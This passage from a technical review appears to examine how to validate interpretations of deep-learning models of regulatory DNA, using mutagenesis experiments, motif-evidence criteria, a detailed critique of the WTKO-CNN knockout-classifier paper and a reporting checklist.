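Saturation mutagenesis is the laboratory version of ISM. Researchers make copies of a regulatory element that together contain every possible single-letter change, and place each copy next to a reporter gene and an identifying barcode. They then put the copies into cells and measure how much RNA each one produces relative to the amount of its DNA. *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution* (Kircher, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of such experiments.

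The results can be compared directly with ISM, because both measure the effect of changing a letter. They are less suitable for judging methods that measure contribution, such as DeepLIFT, which can rightly give high scores to redundant sites that have little effect when mutated alone. *varCADD*, a paper on predicting harmful variants, points out that these experiments cover only a few places in the genome. A model that does well on twenty elements could do badly elsewhere.

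The newest large dataset of this kind covers fewer elements in more depth. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* (Lalanne, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of mutating every letter in 300-letter regions of five mouse enhancers. In the four enhancers with clear activity, between 47% and 73% of positions were sensitive to mutation. Of the 970 mutations that clearly lowered activity, 710 (73%) weakened a predicted site for a transcription factor already known to work in that cell type. This supports the usual practice of explaining regulatory DNA by known motifs, though the other 27% of these mutations lack such an explanation.

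A motif match was much less informative. Each enhancer had 20 to 37 predicted sites for these factors, but mutations that weakened the match more also changed the activity more at only 8 to 15 of them. The strength of a site also predicted its importance poorly (R² = 0.14). So an importance map that gives a low score to a good motif match may well be right. None of the 40-letter fragments containing one of the working sites had much activity, so these sites were necessary but not sufficient.

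The experiment also shows that a reporter assay is an imperfect standard. In one enhancer, most of the activity came from a stretch of about 100 letters. A 300-letter fragment was ten times as active with that stretch at one end as at the other, apparently because the stretch was then closer to the reporter gene's promoter. A network trained on DNA accessibility in the genome cannot account for this effect. Nagai and colleagues warn that when a model disagrees with a different assay, the cause may be the measurement rather than the biology.

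Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running experiments that measure the same quantity the model predicts. BPNet suggested that some transcription factors help others to bind but not the other way round. The BPNet study tested this by using CRISPR to mutate single motifs in the genome of mouse stem cells and measuring binding again, and the results confirmed the direction. The DeepSTARR study measured the activity of more than 40,000 natural and mutated enhancers from flies and humans. It confirmed that two copies of the same motif can differ greatly in importance, depending on the letters next to them and their distance to other motifs. This was a demanding test because a list of known motifs would have predicted no difference.

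Another test is to remove the protein instead of its binding site. Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, trained a model called seq2PRINT to predict footprints, which are places where a bound protein shields the DNA from the ATAC-seq enzyme. They scrambled CTCF's motif in the model's input and compared the predicted changes with measurements from cells that had lost their CTCF protein. The correlation was 0.93 when averaged over many sites, but the median for individual sites was 0.66. Averaging cancels out errors at individual sites, so a high correlation after averaging is good evidence for a motif's general effect but weaker evidence for any single importance map.

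Some experiments now test mutations chosen using a model. *Retracing and rewriting the evolutionary trajectories of mammalian developmental enhancers*, a companion to the study by Lalanne and colleagues, used ChromBPNet to pick series of single-letter changes predicted to raise or lower the accessibility of the same five enhancers by up to 100-fold. The researchers built and measured the first 50 steps of each series. Raising and lowering activity did not work equally well, so success in one direction is not enough to show that a model is right about the other.

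Laboratory tests are most convincing when they include sites with low importance scores. If researchers mutate only the ten highest-scoring sites and all ten mutations change enhancer activity, the scores may have added nothing, because mutating any good motif match in an active enhancer might have had the same effect. Mutating ten low-scoring matches to the same motif would show whether the scores help identify which matches affect activity.

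### Accurate across the genome, unreliable between individuals

Many models that predict well across the genome do poorly at predicting differences between people. The two tasks sound alike, but a model can succeed at one and fail completely at the other. Take three imaginary genes measured in two people:

| Gene | Person 1, measured | Person 2, measured | Person 1, predicted | Person 2, predicted |
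|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| C | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

The correlation between the measured and predicted values is above 0.99, yet the model gets the direction of the difference between the two people wrong for every gene. A model can predict well across genes by learning only which features usually accompany high activity, but to predict differences between people it must also learn what happens when one of those features changes.

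Rockenbach and colleagues tested their plant model on two varieties of oilseed rape. One version of the model explained 54% of the variation in activity across genes from families excluded from its training data. For the 100 genes with the largest predicted differences between the varieties, the model correctly predicted which variety had the higher activity in 77.5% of cases. Accuracy fell to 60.4% for the top 1,000 genes. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. These accuracies may be slightly too high because they trained the version used for this comparison on all the genes of one of the two varieties.

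Nagai and colleagues think that such failures come mainly from the training data, not the models' design. Most models learn from one reference genome, which contains only one version of each region. Further training on the genomes and gene activity of many people improves predictions for the genes and people in the data, but not for new genes or populations. People differ at relatively few positions, and they tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the data rarely show what one variant does by itself.

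This limits what we can conclude from an importance map. A gradient or an ISM score predicts the effect of changing the sequence, and high accuracy across the genome is weak evidence that such predictions are correct. Editing the input can confirm that the model relies on a site, but to conclude that a mutation there would reduce binding, we also need to know that the model has accurately predicted measured effects of mutations.

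The problem is probably less severe for a classifier of transcription factor binding than for a model of gene activity. Binding depends mostly on nearby DNA, while gene activity also depends on distant enhancers and on differences between people unrelated to that stretch of DNA. But it is still worth testing the classifier on variants before using its maps to interpret them.

### When a known motif is missing

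If the explanation of a protein's classifier omits the protein's well-known motif, the explanation may still be correct, although researchers sometimes treat the omission as a failure. The model may not use the motif because it is equally common in both classes, or because the network found an easier signal, such as GC content or a partner protein's motif that is nearly always present in the same regions.

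The insertion and removal tests described earlier can distinguish these cases from a faulty explanation. If neither test changes the output, the explanation was probably right to leave the motif out. If inserting the motif raises the output, the fault probably lies in the importance scores or the clustering. The known motif may also do little in these cells. Judging only by single mutations, more than half of the predicted sites in some of the enhancers that Lalanne and colleagues studied may have had little effect.

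The share of known motifs that a method recovers depends on both the quality of the model and the quality of the explanation. It is more useful for comparing explanation methods on the same model, since they all start from what that model has learned.

### What would support a new motif

Matches to known motifs show that an analysis can find real motifs, but not how often it also finds false ones. Suppose an analysis finds 20 motifs, of which 16 match known ones. The 80% match rate can't be used as the probability that the other four are real, because the 16 were counted as correct only because they match. Artefacts are likely to be more common among the other four, since there is no reason for an enzyme's sequence preference or a piece of a repeat to resemble a known motif.

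The new deep learning collection in JASPAR has the same limitation. Its 353 motif patterns come from BPNet models, and Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the patterns by matching them with existing matrices. Such matching is a sensible way to build a reliable collection, but it can't confirm a pattern that no earlier experiment has found. Comparing a new network's motifs with the collection is also a less independent test than it looks if the network was trained on the same ChIP-seq data as the BPNet models.

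Support for a new motif has to come from evidence that could have gone against it:

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The motif returns when the network trains again with other seeds and other held-out chromosomes | An accident of one training run |
| It also appears with an assay that uses a different enzyme | An enzyme preference |
| Its instances are not mostly copies of one repeat | A piece of mobile DNA |
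| Inserting it changes the output, and inserting a scrambled version does not | Base composition, or an error in scoring or clustering |
| A purified protein binds it outside the cell | A pattern that merely occurs near real sites |
| Mutating it in cells changes binding or accessibility there | A correlation that the cell doesn't use |

The first four kinds of evidence need only a computer and existing data, so they are worth collecting before running an experiment. Only the last two test the biology directly, and they measure different things. A protein that binds a motif in a test tube may never reach it in the cell, and even when a mutation has an effect in the cell, the protein responsible may remain unknown.

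Hu and colleagues found 106 motifs with seq2PRINT. Most of the examples they describe are known motifs or combinations of them, but several have strong footprints and match nothing in the database. These are good candidates for new protein-binding motifs, because a footprint suggests that something is shielding the DNA. However, the footprints aren't fully independent evidence, since the model learned to predict them, and the effects of removing these motifs are also the model's predictions. An experiment that identifies the protein would be much stronger evidence.

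JASPAR's curators require independent evidence for motifs in the main collection and keep other good-quality motifs in a separate collection labelled "unvalidated". For the 2026 release, they re-examined 638 unvalidated motifs and found enough support to promote 41. The other 597 may still be real, since in many cases nobody has done the experiment, particularly for motifs that two proteins bind together.

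## Judging a published analysis step by step

Readers of a published analysis usually see the final motifs and have to judge whether the steps behind them were sound. *WTKO-CNN* (Dey, 2026) is a good test case because its analysis runs from training a classifier to naming transcription factors. The data come from knockout experiments in mice, in which researchers disable one gene and compare the altered cells with normal ones. A small convolutional network, also called WTKO-CNN, classifies each region from its DNA alone as accessible specifically in normal cells or specifically in knockout cells.

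| Missing protein | Its role | Normal-specific and knockout-specific regions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelA | Part of NF-κB, a transcription factor active in inflammation | 3,722 and 6,164 | 68% |
| EBF1 | A transcription factor that B cells need | 58,955 in total | 79% |
| LSD1 | An enzyme that removes chemical marks from the proteins that package DNA | 315 and 733 | 84% |

Dey concludes that the method finds the motifs that distinguish normal from knockout cells. The paper has no limitations section, so readers have to work out the limits themselves. The data and code are public, so anyone can run most of the missing checks.

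### The labels and the accuracy

The EBF1 labels are probably less certain than the number of regions suggests. They depend on whether a region was detected, so a region just above the detection threshold in normal cells and just below it in knockout cells counts as normal-specific. In other EBF1-knockout data, *A single microRNA miR-195 rescues the arrested B cell development* reports only 2,809 regions that differed in accessibility. The two analyses used different data and criteria, but the twentyfold gap suggests that many of the 58,955 regions barely differ.

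Dey trained on most chromosomes and tested on chromosomes 6 and 7, which is sound. But Dey had no separate validation set and also used the test set to choose which network to report. Dey kept the version with the highest test accuracy from 100 passes through the training data, repeated the training several times and reported the best run.

This can inflate the result more when the test set is smaller. The published clusters contain 2,322 extracts for RelA and 243 for LSD1, and Dey took three extracts from each test sequence, so the test sets had about 774 and 81 sequences. A classifier that guessed at random would average 50% accuracy, but the best of 100 independent random classifiers would typically reach about 55% on 774 sequences and 64% on 81. Successive versions of one network resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

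Even without any inflation, an accuracy of 84% on 81 sequences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 75% to 90%. The LSD1 network also had about 93,000 weights and only about 550 training sequences. The EBF1 accuracy of 79% is probably the most reliable of the three because it is based on far more data.

The RelA network reached about 92% accuracy on its training data and 68% on the test data. Dey calls this gap small in one passage and mentions overfitting in another, but 24 percentage points is a clear sign of overfitting. Some of the network's gradients may therefore reflect details it memorised from the training sequences.

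Dey compared WTKO-CNN with other neural networks but not with anything simpler. One simple baseline can be calculated from the paper's tables. The motif of FOS, one of the AP-1 proteins, occurs in 59.8% of the knockout-specific test regions and 37.0% of the normal-specific ones. If the classes are the same size, a rule that calls regions with the motif knockout-specific and all others normal-specific would be right (59.8 + 63.0)/2 = 61% of the time. The network's 68% is only seven points better. For LSD1, the same rule with the motif of the protein Twist2 gives 71%, although that is optimistic because the motif is chosen after seeing the test data.

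The paper is also unclear about how the network received its inputs. The methods describe a 600-letter window centred on each region's strongest signal, but the pseudocode pads sequences of varying length to 600 letters. The original regions ranged from 150 to 2,567 letters, so if the code pads the short ones, the network could use length as a shortcut.

### From gradients to extracts

Dey calculated the gradient of the logit, which is better than using the probability, and scored each position by the largest absolute value among its four letters. Some of these scores may be arbitrary, because Dey didn't subtract the mean gradient. Taking absolute values also removed the sign, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a motif favours the normal or the knockout class.

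The next step is to select the three highest-scoring positions in every test sequence and cut out the letters around each one. The text gives the length of each extract as 20 letters, but the formula runs from p − 6 to p + 7, which is 13 letters under the usual programming convention. The error is probably in the formula, because all the published consensus sequences for RelA and LSD1 are longer than 13 letters and many have exactly 20. If the extracts were only 13 letters long, one centred near an end of EBF1's 12-letter site would have cut off part of the site.

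The top-three rule causes a more serious problem, because even an untrained network would have produced 2,322 extracts from the RelA test set. The three positions may also be adjacent. Extracts centred on adjacent positions share 19 of their 20 letters, so the analysis can count one piece of DNA as three separate findings.

Dey reports no control with shuffled sequences or random positions, but we can estimate what random positions would give for AP-1. About 48% of the RelA test regions contain the motif, and a random 20-letter extract has a 14/581 chance of covering a given seven-letter site. So 2,322 random extracts should include about 27 complete sites. If the extracts chosen with saliency maps include several hundred, the maps clearly highlight AP-1 sites. The paper doesn't report how many they include, but it should be easy to count them with the public code.

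### From extracts to factor names

Dey grouped the extracts by comparing their one-hot encodings position by position, without first lining up the motifs. The similarity of two extracts is therefore the share of positions with the same letter. Two random extracts match at about 25% of positions, and two that have the AP-1 site TGACTCA in the same place match at about 51%. But if the site is one letter further along in one of them, none of the site's overlapping letters match, and the similarity falls to about 18%, which is lower than for two random extracts.

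This probably explains why none of the ten RelA consensus sequences contains the AP-1 site. Dey ran MEME, which does align sites, on each cluster separately. It found motifs that fully match TGASTCA in three of the clusters, so it partly made up for the poor clustering.

Dey treats the cluster with the most extracts as the main difference between the classes. For RelA, Dey names cluster 4, an AP-1 cluster with 336 extracts, but cluster 7 has 350, and its consensus is mostly a run of As. In the LSD1 data, the largest cluster has 111 of the 243 extracts, and its consensus is almost all Cs. These runs suggest that the networks rely partly on base composition. Cluster size is also a poor measure of importance because it doesn't show how much the motif changes the output.

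Tomtom then matched the motifs to known factors. Readers can check each match by looking in the motif for the core letters of the factor's binding site. In the motifs below, letters other than A, C, G and T stand for two or more alternatives, and N stands for any letter.

| Cluster | Name given | Motif | Does the name fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelA, 4 | AP-1 | MTGASWCA | Yes, it fits TGASTCA completely |
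| RelA, 0 | ETS family | SYCABTGCCTSC | Doubtful, since it lacks the family's core, GGAA, on both strands |
| RelA, 5 | SIX factors, in the bZIP family | TCAGGTTATA | The family is wrong, since SIX factors are homeodomain proteins |
| LSD1, 1 | bHLH family | WGNSADCCTGCY | Doubtful, since it lacks the family's core, CANNTG |
| LSD1, 2 | MAX, a bHLH factor | CACGTG | Yes, but the cluster has only 15 extracts |

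Two cluster names in the EBF1 data appear to be swapped. The cluster named after the RUNX family matches EBF1's site at 10 of 12 letters, while the cluster named EBF1 contains two copies of CCACA, which is part of the RUNX site.

The doubtful LSD1 name matters most because Dey relies on that cluster to call bHLH factors the main difference between the classes. The cluster's motif resembles one bHLH site, CACCTG, at every letter except the first. HOMER, which Dey used for validation, provides better evidence for the conclusion. It found the Twist2 motif in 51% of normal-specific test regions and 9% of knockout-specific ones.

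Dey also derived motifs from the first-layer filters of five training runs, keeping only patterns that recurred across runs. This is a strength because it removes patterns that depend on one random seed. But the network uses ReLUs and a first pooling block of 2, which together usually spread motifs over several filters. Dey also accepted database matches at an uncorrected p < 0.05, which allows dozens of chance matches per motif. In the LSD1 results, the filter motif CCSCGCGCCC appears twice, matched once to SP1 and its relatives and once to a group that includes the bHLH factors HES1 and TCF4. The motif contains no A or T, so it can't include CANNTG, the sequence that bHLH factors typically bind.

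### What the three datasets support

The EBF1 data provide a real positive control. *Dynamic EBF1 occupancy directs sequential epigenetic and transcriptional events in B-cell programming* (Li, Cauchy and colleagues, 2018) found that EBF1 binds before the DNA becomes accessible. Some regions should therefore stay closed without EBF1, and its motif should help identify them. *EBF1 primes B-lymphoid enhancers and limits the myeloid bias* also examined regions around EBF1 motifs that were less accessible in knockout progenitor cells. WTKO-CNN recovered the motif, even if the labels were swapped, and noise alone is unlikely to have produced that result.

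The positive control supports the analysis as a whole, but it doesn't show that the saliency maps added anything, because HOMER also found the EBF1 motif without a neural network. To show that the maps helped, Dey would need to compare the extracts with random ones, or insert the motif into sequences and measure the change in the logit.

The RUNX motifs are harder to interpret. Dey suggests that RUNX factors compensate for the missing EBF1, but the knockout cells may instead have become a different kind of cell. When Nechanitzky, Akbas and colleagues deleted the gene in cells already committed to becoming B cells, those cells turned into T cells and innate lymphoid cells (*Transcription factor EBF1 is essential for the maintenance of B cell identity*, 2013). In a doctoral thesis, Tingvall Gustafsson describes EBF1 and another factor, PAX5, as driving a switch to stable B-cell identity. If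 that switch fails, thousands of regions could differ as an indirect effect of losing EBF1, and the RUNX motifs may reflect the new cell type.

The RelA data have no such positive control, because the NF-κB motif is missing from the published cluster motifs, filter motifs and HOMER results. The closest candidate is the consensus of cluster 1, which begins GGGGATTGCT and fits the usual NF-κB pattern, GGGRNWYYCC, at 8 of 10 positions. We would expect about two fits that good by chance when searching ten consensus sequences on both strands.

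The method may have worked even though the motif is missing. NF-κB is mostly inactive until a signal such as an infection activates it, so RelA may have kept few regions open in these fibroblasts. The data also come from a study of genetic compensation, in which cells respond to a damaged gene by raising the activity of related genes. A relative of RelA could therefore bind the same sites.

AP-1 almost certainly distinguishes the two classes in the RelA data, since HOMER, the clusters and the filters all point to it. Dey relates this to known interactions between AP-1 and NF-κB. That is possible, but AP-1 helps keep DNA open in many cell types, so differences in growth or stress between the two cultures could have the same effect. With only two samples of each type, such differences are hard to exclude.

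LSD1 is an enzyme that doesn't recognise a particular DNA sequence, so it has no motif of its own. The bHLH result is a reasonable hypothesis from a small dataset. It would be more convincing if it held up on other chromosomes and against a baseline that uses only GC content.

Dey describes HOMER's results as independent validation, but HOMER analysed the same test regions as the network. Its results also can't show that the network uses the motifs or that the proteins bind. HOMER's p-values compare each class with background DNA rather than with the other class, and AP-1 is highly significant in both. The percentages are more useful here because they let readers compare normal-specific and knockout-specific regions directly.

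### How common these gaps are

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 86% of the papers used only one explanation method, which suggests that such gaps are common. WTKO-CNN would count as using two, since the survey's instructions list saliency maps and filter motifs separately. But saliency maps score positions in single sequences, while filter motifs summarise what a layer responds to, so they are only a weak check on each other.

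Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, classified each paper using ten worked examples as a guide, then checked its own answers in a second pass. One of the researchers compared its answers with their own for 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% overall and 96% on the type of validation. An error rate of 4% would affect about 143 of the 3,575 papers, more than the roughly 100 coded as having laboratory tests. The true share with such tests could therefore be well above or below the reported 2.81%, though it would still be small.

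The search was also very broad, covering gene-activity and protein studies and matching any abstract that combined a term such as "attention mechanism" or "feature importance" with words for genomics and prediction. Zhou and colleagues don't describe removing irrelevant papers. Many of the papers may therefore be unrelated to sequence classifiers, and some may mention attention only as part of a network's design. The 86% is good evidence that researchers rarely compare explanation methods, but it isn't a precise estimate for convolutional networks.

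### A reporting checklist

Zhou and colleagues sort their guidelines by effort and consider the low-effort ones mandatory. They advise researchers to stop if the explanation methods strongly disagree or do little better than chance. Stopping seems right when the results are close to chance, but disagreement is worth a closer look first, since methods that measure sensitivity can rightly give different results from methods that measure contribution.

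Their guidelines focus on the explanation, but some of WTKO-CNN's main problems come earlier, in the choice of network and the lack of simple baselines. The checklist below therefore adds entries on the classifier, motif names and editing motifs.

| Effort | What to report |
|---|---|
| Low: the classifier | Which data decided the settings and when to stop training (never the test data) |
| | The accuracy of GC content, length and the best single motif, and the spread across training runs |
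| Low: the explanation | Scores from at least three different kinds of method, and how well they agree |
| | The same analysis with random scores and with shuffled sequences |
| | A numerical definition of success, chosen before looking at the maps |
| | Results for all test sequences, and how any examples were chosen |
| | For each named motif, the number of separate sequences behind it and a corrected significance value |
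| Moderate | The change in output after masking high-scoring positions, compared with random ones |
| | The change in logit after removing or inserting each named motif |
| | Separate results for confident and uncertain predictions, GC-rich and AT-rich sequences, and promoters and enhancers |
| High | Laboratory tests of sites drawn at random from the whole range of scores, with the targets registered in advance and every result reported |
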